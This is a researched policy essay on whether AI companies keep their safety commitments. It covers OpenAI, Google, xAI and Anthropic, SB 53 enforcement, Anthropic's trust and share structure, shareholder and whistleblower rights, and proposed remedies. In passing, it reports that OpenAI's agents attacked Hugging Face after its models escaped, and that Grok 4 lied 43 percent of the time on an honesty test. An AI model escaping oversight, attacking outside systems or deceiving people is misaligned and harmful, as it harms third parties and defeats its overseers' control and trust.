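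The companies scored highest on labeling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92 percent. Companies that made no models for generating images or sound passed automatically, which raised the average. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

The scores are a better guide to what companies disclose than to what they do. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may guard its model weights well but say little about it, since the details could help a thief, and only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. The method could also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety groups, although a New Mexico jury later found that it had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience.

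The promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check. Sixteen companies signed them and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, the original sixteen by February 2025. The strongest clause, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), committed each company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below limits it had set itself.

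According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by December 2025. None of the three Chinese signatories had done so, and neither had France's Mistral. In this case, not publishing counts as a failure to keep the commitment, because the companies had promised to publish.

Judging whether the 12 companies follow their frameworks is much harder. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. In February 2025, the Midas Project, the watchdog that later complained about OpenAI, concluded that most of the original signatories had not fully kept the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds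 AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers general safety practices as well as promises. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The experts used public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

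A company directly loses points for not answering the survey, because answering is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized, so the grade partly measures agreement with the institute. The experts stopped collecting evidence on June 3, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI's first place for risk assessment doesn't take the attack into account.

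Separately from the grades, the index's reviewers reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over four years. Compute, or computing power, is the most expensive thing an AI researcher needs, so the figure made the announcement unusually convincing.

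Both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and that the team never got close to the promised 20 percent. OpenAI had apparently not told the team how the 20 percent would be calculated, so the promise could have meant an equal share every year, or almost nothing for three years and the rest in the fourth.

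Five senators asked OpenAI that summer whether it would honor the pledge. The company replied that it had committed at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety "across the entire company". That differs from the original pledge, which was for research on controlling superintelligence, because "safety" could include the filters that stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice.

The pledge has also shrunk relative to OpenAI's total computing capacity, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's finance chief has put that capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, so a fifth of the 2023 figure is about 2 percent of the 2025 figure. The true share may be higher, since "secured" could include capacity OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

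OpenAI has never published figures showing whether it kept the promise. The insiders' accounts suggest it broke the promise in spirit. But the four years do not end until July 2027, and outsiders cannot rule out that OpenAI is giving the compute to other teams. If OpenAI lists before then, investors could ask for the figures.

### Google's late report and xAI's missed deadline

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. It called the model its most intelligent and opened it to nonpaying users within days. Under the White House commitments, Google had promised reports, including safety test results, for "all new significant model public releases".

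Google said the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. It published a six-page document 22 days after the release and a fuller one later in April. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which also called for openness. Google said it was honoring them.

Google broke its White House promise for 22 days before keeping it. The promise covered public releases, and the model was public even though Google called it experimental. People who used it during that time could not read what Google's tests had found. Google's best defense is that neither promise set a deadline.

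xAI's case is simpler because it set its own date. On February 10, 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, it published a draft framework that applied only to future models it had not started developing. It promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed in May without a new version or a public explanation. In July xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report. It published the final framework and a report on Grok 4 on August 20, more than three months late.

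The framework did include a numerical limit, which most others lack. xAI said it would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK, and it reported that Grok 4 lied 43 percent of the time. The company kept this commitment, which was precise and easy to check, but the standard was so low that it offered little protection.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

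Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy made if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards for a model that reached a certain level of dangerous ability. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as the original policy is quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

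Anthropic kept an important part of this policy. In May 2025 it switched on its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for a model that it thought might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The company also reported small failures, such as finishing a set of tests three days late in 2024.

But on May 14, 2025, eight days before switching on the safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard. The standard no longer required protection against certain insiders who already had access to the systems that handle model weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, pointed out the timing. Anthropic had listed the change in its published revision history, but the change made the promise easier to keep just before it took effect.

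The larger change came on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0. According to Firstpost, Anthropic confirmed that it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to pause or delay models when its safety measures had not kept up with them. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The safeguards it considers adequate for the most dangerous models are mostly in the second group, and it promises to follow those only when it is confident that the relevant competitors are doing the same.

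Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

1. Its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer studies did not show that the risk was high either.
2. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness than safety.
3. It might be impossible for one company to meet the strictest requirements alone. Experts at the research organization RAND thought that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

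Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the latest of four smaller revisions. In it, the company added that the world could end up less safe if Anthropic paused while careless competitors continued, but conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen".

In November Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI research, which version 3.4 defines as roughly doubling the pace of progress. If it does, that version requires Anthropic to work on stronger security, keep and analyze records of its development work, test its models' alignment, and publish risk reports that an outside expert reviews. Under the earlier approach, Anthropic would have had to put the required safeguards in place or stop.

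### Pauses that companies made anyway

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again from September 20 to October 1. In August it also said it would overhaul its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but later in the year it delayed a training run for more than a month.

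These pauses show that a company can stop without a written promise to do so. But OpenAI paused only after its models had escaped. An if-then commitment is supposed to make a company stop before that happens, at a point outsiders know in advance.

The main promises in these cases ended in four different ways:

| Promise | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories: publish a safety framework | 12 of 20 had done so by December 2025 | Kept by 12, some of them late; broken by 8 |
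| Anthropic: stricter safeguards for models that might help make biological weapons | In place since May 2025 | Kept |
| Google: a safety report for each major new model | Arrived 22 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro | Broken, then kept |
| xAI: a final framework within three months | Took more than six | Broken |
| Anthropic: pause if safety falls behind | Removed in February 2026 | Rewritten before it applied |
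| OpenAI: 20 percent of compute for controlling superintelligence | No figures published | Impossible to check |

The fifth row depends on Anthropic's own judgment. The company says some models clearly approached its thresholds without definitely crossing them, and that it applied the stricter safeguards to them as a precaution. Nobody outside the company could have said with confidence that it was time to pause.

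### Honest updating or escape?

The case for rewriting a safety policy is that people who make rules for future technology will get things wrong. In 2023 Anthropic was setting rules for models that could do little more than chat. Following a rule the company knows is mistaken, only because it promised to, does not make anyone safer. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticized the new version but thought that breaking the commitments officially now showed more integrity than breaking them silently later.

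The opposing argument is that a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic already had competitors when it made its promise in 2023, and the promise made no exception for them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* nonetheless reports an executive's explanation that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A critic in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had invited outsiders to hold it accountable. Some of those outsiders may have joined the company, or stopped criticizing it, because they believed the policy was binding.

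Anthropic's second and third reasons are better than its first. One company can't secure its models against the best-equipped governments without help, and a promise to do the impossible would have ended in a permanent halt or a breach. Ambiguous test results are a reason to write a clearer threshold, but they don't explain why a company should stop promising to pause when a threshold is clearly crossed.

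Companies also do not always tell readers clearly what they have changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 were weakened, removed or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. Where a company had published an explanation of its changes, readers could not clearly identify 64 percent of the changes from it, and 30 percent were not mentioned even in general terms. Companies were more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them.

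Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contained 86 such changes. The company explained the main one at length but left 27 out of its explanation. One of these ended a commitment to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it did not for this revision, its largest.

Zhu's figures are approximate. AI models did much of the sorting under rules that Zhu wrote, and no second person independently checked the results. The models disagreed fairly often about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. Zhu does not claim that the companies meant to hide anything, since someone writing a summary may naturally describe the new ideas and forget the deletions.

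On this evidence, Anthropic's February rewrite both updated its commitments and let it escape a constraint. The company announced the central change openly, as Google did when it withdrew its weapons pledge, and before any known breach. But the change also freed Anthropic, nine months before it sold shares, from the one commitment that could have forced it to fall behind its competitors. The measures it offered instead, mainly regular risk reports, help outsiders see danger coming but do not oblige the company to stop.

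### The first complaints under SB 53

The Midas Project made the first public complaint under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without special safeguards.

OpenAI's defense depended on the model being unable to work alone for long periods. But Nolan reported that the company acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure how long the model could do so and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own. Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, read the relevant documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

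OpenAI's reading would mean that it wrote a rule whose trigger it could not reliably measure, while the Midas Project's would mean that OpenAI reinterpreted a promise after it had become inconvenient. A court could decide which reading is right, but by early December the attorney general had announced no penalty under SB 53 for this complaint or for the group's second complaint, made in September, about missing risk assessments.

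State lawmakers held a hearing on August 10 about the attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53, according to Mission Local. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the attack but limited them to an 18-day period, even though it had noticed irregular activity in May. Both groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

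California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta's November lawsuit relied on older laws instead.

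SB 53 may also not cover the best-known promises. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The state could still act if the voluntary policy contained misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but breaking a promise that appears only there might not be an offense. Zhu found that Anthropic had taken down the three earlier versions of the compliance document, so readers can see the list of changes but cannot check it against the old text.

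xAI's framework raises a more basic question. Zhu counted 44 substantive changes in the version xAI published in June 2026, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment, and found no public explanation for any of them, although SB 53 requires companies to give reasons for material changes. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the company may have given its reasons somewhere Zhu did not find. Bonta's office could find out by asking xAI for the document.

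## Who can make a listed AI company keep its word?

State officials can punish false statements and a few kinds of broken promise. Directors, shareholders and employees are best placed to hold an AI company to its other promises.

### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company must put the company and its shareholders first. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must also weigh the public purpose in the company's charter and the interests of people the company materially affects. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) noted that Anthropic was about to become the most valuable public benefit corporation.

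Public benefit corporation status mainly protects directors who already want to put the company's purpose ahead of profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. A public benefit corporation's charter is meant to let directors refuse such an offer.

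The law does much less to force reluctant directors to act. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to the public, so someone harmed by an AI model cannot sue them for striking the wrong balance. Only shareholders can sue, and together they must own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on November 20, $2 million was about 22,500 shares, which a pension fund could easily hold.

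Winning such a case would be much harder. A court must accept an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. If Anthropic's directors skipped a safety test to stay ahead of a rival, they could say they had weighed the public interest and concluded that the world would be less safe if a careless competitor took the lead. The company already makes a similar argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

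A company can also give up its public benefit status. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped the designation in May 2024 without announcing it. CNBC reported the change more than a year later.

### Who controls Anthropic's board

Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, although one of those seats needs additional approval. The seven co-founders control the election of the other three through a single special share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, set out the five classes of stock:

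| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9 percent of the general vote between them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
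| T | The trust (one share) | No | Elects most of the board |

Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. The founders' share lapses only when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If they cannot reach a majority on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

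The IPO made the trust easier to scrutinize. On October 7, the LessWrong user loops complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the agreement governing the trust was secret. On October 22, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article that Bilanz published in translation, still called the trust opaque. Anthropic published the agreement with its S-1 on October 26.

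Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Four of the five positions are filled, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

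The trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It acts mainly by choosing directors, which is a slow way to stop an imminent product release.

The trust has a more direct say in one situation. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately. But when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar dangers, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. This check is valuable because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting. However, it is part of a voluntary policy that Anthropic has rewritten before.

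If the trustees neglected their job, few people could make them do it. Sharma found that the trustees, the company and the founders' company can enforce the trust agreement. Other shareholders can do so only if they have held 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Anthropic has about 17 billion shares, and roughly a third of them carry no vote, so a tenth of the voting shares would cost around $90 billion at the IPO price.

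Mowshowitz also read the S-1 as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The structure therefore limits shareholders' power to push for faster profits at the expense of Anthropic's safety promises, but it equally limits their power to make the founders keep those promises.

Anthropic's suppliers can enforce their contracts, some of which reward growth. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner put Google's remaining financing after the IPO at $10 billion and found no evidence that any supplier had used its rights to pressure Anthropic.

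Sharma suggests that boards test whether they could afford to delay a product by 90 days. Anthropic could probably pay its suppliers during such a delay. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year after September 30, or about $17 billion every 90 days if the payments are even. The company kept about $117 billion from its share sales. Lost revenue and impatient customers would add to the cost of a delay, but Anthropic would find it hard to claim that it couldn't afford one.

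### The conditions on OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities' assets. When it restructured in October 2025, it therefore needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. In return they obtained several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns.
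- The foundation's safety committee can require precautions, including halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings.
- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The second condition is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance interests. Two public officials can also enforce it without owning shares. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general could demand similar terms from it.

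The main weakness is that the foundation's directors largely oversee themselves. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of them also sat on the company's board. OpenAI agreed only that within a year at least two foundation directors would not sit on the company's board.

The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face because the attack involved unreleased models. The committee could have demanded stricter controls on experiments, but the public does not know whether it did. California's November lawsuit relied on other laws, not on the restructuring terms.

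### What shareholders can demand

Shareholders in a listed company can ask for a vote on a proposal, such as a request for a report on lobbying or AI safety. The results are usually advisory, but a large vote can embarrass a board into acting. In February 2024, Apple shareholders cast 37.5 percent of their votes for a union federation's proposal that the company report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines.

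To submit a proposal, a shareholder must have held at least $25,000 of stock for a year, or smaller amounts for longer. People who bought Anthropic shares in the IPO therefore cannot qualify before November 2027. Even then, the founders could defeat any proposal with their special share. Outsiders could still work out what other shareholders wanted by subtracting the founders' 50.1 percent from the vote.

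The SEC has made such votes easier for companies to avoid. In February 2025 its staff issued guidance that helped companies leave out proposals about broad social issues. That November the staff announced that, for the annual meeting season ending in September 2026, they would stop ruling on most disputes over whether a company could exclude a proposal. Until then, companies usually asked the staff before leaving one out. Without a ruling, a shareholder who objects has to go to court, which can cost far more than the shares are worth. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has also questioned whether Delaware law gives shareholders any right to advisory votes. Companies reasonably complain that they spend money answering proposals that hardly anyone supports, but the staff used to screen out many of those.

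The SEC also changed its position on shareholder lawsuits. For decades, it in effect kept companies from going public if they required shareholders to settle disputes in private arbitration, but it reversed that position on September 17, 2025. Arbitration is usually confidential, and a company can combine it with a ban on class actions, in which many investors sue together. Such a ban can deter small investors from bringing claims, because few people would pay for a lawyer to recover a few hundred dollars on their own.

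SpaceX's bylaws send most disputes to the Texas Business Court first, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026), and require arbitration if a final judgment holds that the dispute does not belong exclusively in that court. Since only federal courts can hear claims under Rule 10b-5, investors who sue over a misleading interview could easily end up in arbitration. The bylaws also ban class actions wherever the case is heard and waive the right to a jury trial.

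SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus about restrictions on shareholder lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) described the result as federal securities litigation without the class action. Fortune (2026) quoted a protest letter that called it "a meaningful diminution of legal rights".

Courts may not uphold all of SpaceX's terms. In 2020, Delaware's highest court let companies require investors to bring certain claims in federal court, but The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026) found that SpaceX's terms go considerably further. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* were certain that someone would challenge the terms and warned that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

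Anthropic does not appear to have followed SpaceX in requiring shareholders to arbitrate disputes. It is a Delaware company, and Delaware forbids companies to force shareholders into arbitration over internal corporate disputes. Accounts of its new charter do not mention an arbitration clause. *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses*, an opinion article published in Chief Investment Officer just before Anthropic's S-1, counted more than 330 IPOs in the year after the policy changed and found that only SpaceX had adopted arbitration.

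Class actions matter because they recover far more money for investors than the SEC does. Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* reports that class action settlements returned $3.7 billion in 2024, compared with $345 million through SEC enforcement. Labaton is a law firm that represents investors, so it has an interest in the comparison. Court cases can also bring out internal documents that arbitration would keep private, which may matter more to the public than the money.

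SpaceX's shareholders have few other options. The Texas Lawbook reported that the company does not plan to have a majority of independent directors. It also reported that Musk can already vote 1.3 billion shares that he will earn only if he meets goals such as establishing a colony of a million people on Mars. A shareholder must own at least 3 percent of SpaceX to sue its directors on the company's behalf. Traders Union's *SpaceX IPO governance structure raises shareholder accountability risks* valued that stake at about $52.5 billion.

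### What employees can reveal

Employees often know first when a company breaks a safety promise. Since 2011, SEC Rule 21F-17 has barred anyone from using confidentiality agreements or other means to hinder people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The rule covers private companies too. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million to settle charges that its employment agreements had violated the rule. When penalties exceed $1 million, whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30 percent of them.

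In May 2024, Vox revealed that employees who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares had made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman apologized, and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the agreement. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had banned criticism, although it had not tied them to earned shares. It said it would not enforce the bans against people who raised safety concerns.

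In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had required staff to get its permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. Either term would probably have violated SEC Rule 21F-17. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The complaint does not appear to have led to a penalty.

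Once a company is listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids it to punish an employee for reporting suspected securities fraud to a manager, whereas the main law behind the SEC's reward program protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Both laws can leave employees unprotected if they report dangerous conduct that doesn't involve deceiving investors.

California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers at AI companies some protection. It covers employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors every quarter.

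But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a test result had disappeared would have to rely on older, more general laws. SB 53 also does not protect leaks to the press, such as the one that made Frances Haugen's Facebook documents public.

### Can the SEC stop a company from going public because it is dangerous?

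Some critics wanted the SEC to block the AI listings. *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) made that case, mainly on financial grounds, 16 days before Anthropic set its price. Anthropic had promised to pay five suppliers at least $582 billion under contracts it could not cancel, and Scherer feared that small investors and retirees would bear the losses if the company's growth stalled. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the SEC to delay SpaceX's listing because of "troubling gaps" in its books (Law360, *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks*), but SpaceX went ahead at the planned price (Law360, *Gibson Dunn, Davis Polk Launch SpaceX's Record $75B IPO*).

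The SEC can block an offering if the registration statement is false, misleading or incomplete in an important way. It cannot block an offering just because the business is dangerous, if the company has described the danger accurately. In 1933 Congress chose to make companies tell the truth and let investors decide, instead of having officials judge which companies deserved investment.

State regulators used to make such judgments. In December 1980, Massachusetts stopped its residents from buying shares in Apple's IPO because it considered the price too high. Congress took that power away in 1996 for shares listed on the major exchanges.

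The SEC has some power over the timing of a listing. By law, a registration statement takes effect 20 days after filing. Companies normally waive this automatic date, as Anthropic did on the cover of its S-1, and ask the SEC to approve one instead. The agency must then consider the public interest and the protection of investors. It has used this power for more than disclosure, to keep arbitration clauses out of IPOs. In a Consumer Finance Monitor article, a lawyer recalls that SEC staff made a savings institution drop such a clause about 30 years ago.

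The SEC could therefore refuse to set a date until an AI company accepted outside safety audits. The company could respond by withdrawing its waiver and letting the 20 days run. The SEC would then need a false or missing statement to stop the sale, so it would struggle to block a dangerous company that told the truth. A court would also probably doubt that a law about selling shares was meant to control a product's physical dangers.

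For the same reason, the SEC could not easily require the second prospectus that Chakravorti wants, on risks to the public. Congress would probably have to pass a law, and could give the job to an agency that knows more about AI.

### A public register of promises

Outsiders now have to piece together AI companies' promises from blog posts, old web pages and archived copies. A public register would list each promise in the company's own words, with its date, what would count as breaking it, and every later change. Someone independent would have to run the register, since the companies could otherwise delete old versions.

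Medicine has had something similar since 2000. Researchers use ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website that keeps a history of changes, to record what a drug trial will measure. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials published in five leading medical journals with the plans researchers had recorded beforehand. Only nine reported everything correctly. In the others, researchers left out results they had planned to report or added new ones without saying so.

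Nobody could have detected these changes without the records, but the records did not prevent them. In a second study, published in 2020, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Goldacre found that only 41 percent of US trials legally required to publish their results within a year had done so. The government could have fined those responsible for the rest but had not fined anyone. An AI register would need someone with the money to check it and an authority willing to act on the findings.

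The main objection is that a company would fill the register with easy promises and leave out its ambitious ones. The organization running the register could reduce this problem by entering public promises itself, including those executives make in interviews.

### Reports that compare lobbying with public positions

Some oil and mining companies publish reports on whether their lobbying, and that of their trade associations, matches their stated climate policy. Investors demanded many of these reports. In May 2020, 53 percent of votes at Chevron supported a request for one, as did 64 percent at ExxonMobil a year later.

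The reports have had some effect. After its first review, in 2019, Shell left an American refiners' association over differences on climate policy. BP left the same association and two others in 2020. But both companies stayed in the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's most important lobbying group. Both also later weakened their climate targets, which can be another way to make a company's policy and lobbying match. There is little evidence that the reports changed what legislatures did.

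In a similar report, Anthropic would have had to explain why the draft bill it showed lawmakers in October was weaker than the framework it published in June. Google backs the trade group Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53, and would have had to say whether it agreed with the group. The answers would be useful, and the reports would cost very little to produce.

Lobbying reports are weak evidence when companies assess themselves. InfluenceMap, a research group that tracks climate lobbying, has often found that such reports overlook conflicts between a company's lobbying and its public commitments. An AI company should have to attach the letters and draft bills it sent to officials, perhaps after a delay of a few months. Companies would object that this discourages frank advice, even though officials already have the documents.

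### Independent audits

An auditor can see evidence that the public cannot, but the value of an audit depends on the auditor's questions and independence. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC, which checked Facebook's privacy program under the company's 2011 settlement, told the FTC that the controls were working effectively, even though Facebook had known about Cambridge Analytica for more than a year.

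The best evidence on how to improve audits comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Other inspectors repeated some measurements, and auditors later earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

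AI companies generally choose their own evaluators, and neither Anthropic's draft bill nor the FRONTIER Act would end that for every audit. A law could instead make all large developers pay into a fund and let a regulator assign the auditors. The main difficulty is that AI safety, unlike pollution, has no agreed unit of measurement. Anthropic has admitted that its ability to measure alignment may decline, so an honest auditor could still approve a dangerous model. Audits would be more reliable on simpler questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported all the results. Qualified auditors are also scarce, and many have worked for the companies or may want to.

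### Promises in charters and contracts

A company can make a promise harder to break by putting it in its charter, because changing the charter requires a shareholder vote. The charter could name who may pause a release and what evidence requires a pause. Sharma recommends that anyone who overrides a pause record the reasons before the release. But at Anthropic and SpaceX, the founders control the votes needed to change most of the charter, so a promise there would bind them only if another body, such as Anthropic's trust, also had to agree to any change.

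The main objection is that a charter is a bad place for technical rules that may soon be out of date. Anthropic's 2023 danger thresholds, for example, turned out to be ambiguous. A charter is better suited to procedures, such as a rule that the company must not train a more powerful model while its outside evaluators object, unless the trust consents to the training in writing.

Contracts can give people outside a company a reason to enforce its promises. Sharma suggests that business customers negotiate for notice when an AI company changes its safeguards, and for the right to end the contract. A large bank could negotiate these terms, but a person paying $20 a month could not.

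Lenders could also charge more interest when a company breaks a safety promise. Some companies already sell bonds that work this way for climate targets. The Italian energy company Enel missed its 2023 emissions target and had to pay a quarter of a percentage point more on bonds worth billions of euros. But a 2022 World Bank study by Imtiaz Ul Haq and Djeneba Doumbia found that companies often weaken the penalty, for example by setting the target date so late that the higher rate applies for only a short part of the bond's life. Lenders also earn more when the company misses its target, because the extra interest goes to them.

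### Would companies simply promise less?

All these remedies could lead companies to make fewer promises. South Pole, a climate consultancy, surveyed about 1,200 companies in 2022 and found that nearly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicize them, likely in part because they feared criticism. An AI company has even more to fear if it can be sued for breaking a promise, and Anthropic has already removed its promise to pause.

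This argument is a good reason not to punish every broken promise, but a weak reason not to require some promises by law. Lawmakers could, for example, set minimum standards for the safety frameworks that state laws already require. Competition for staff and customers gives companies another reason to make promises, as Amodei argues in defense of his "race to the top". The public would also lose little if companies stopped making promises they did not intend to keep.

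The law could also punish secret changes more heavily than open ones. SB 53 lets a company publish a change to its framework up to 30 days after the change takes effect. If it instead required publication 30 days beforehand, except in emergencies, the company could still correct a mistaken promise, but its employees, its shareholders and the attorney general would have a month to object while the old promise still applied.
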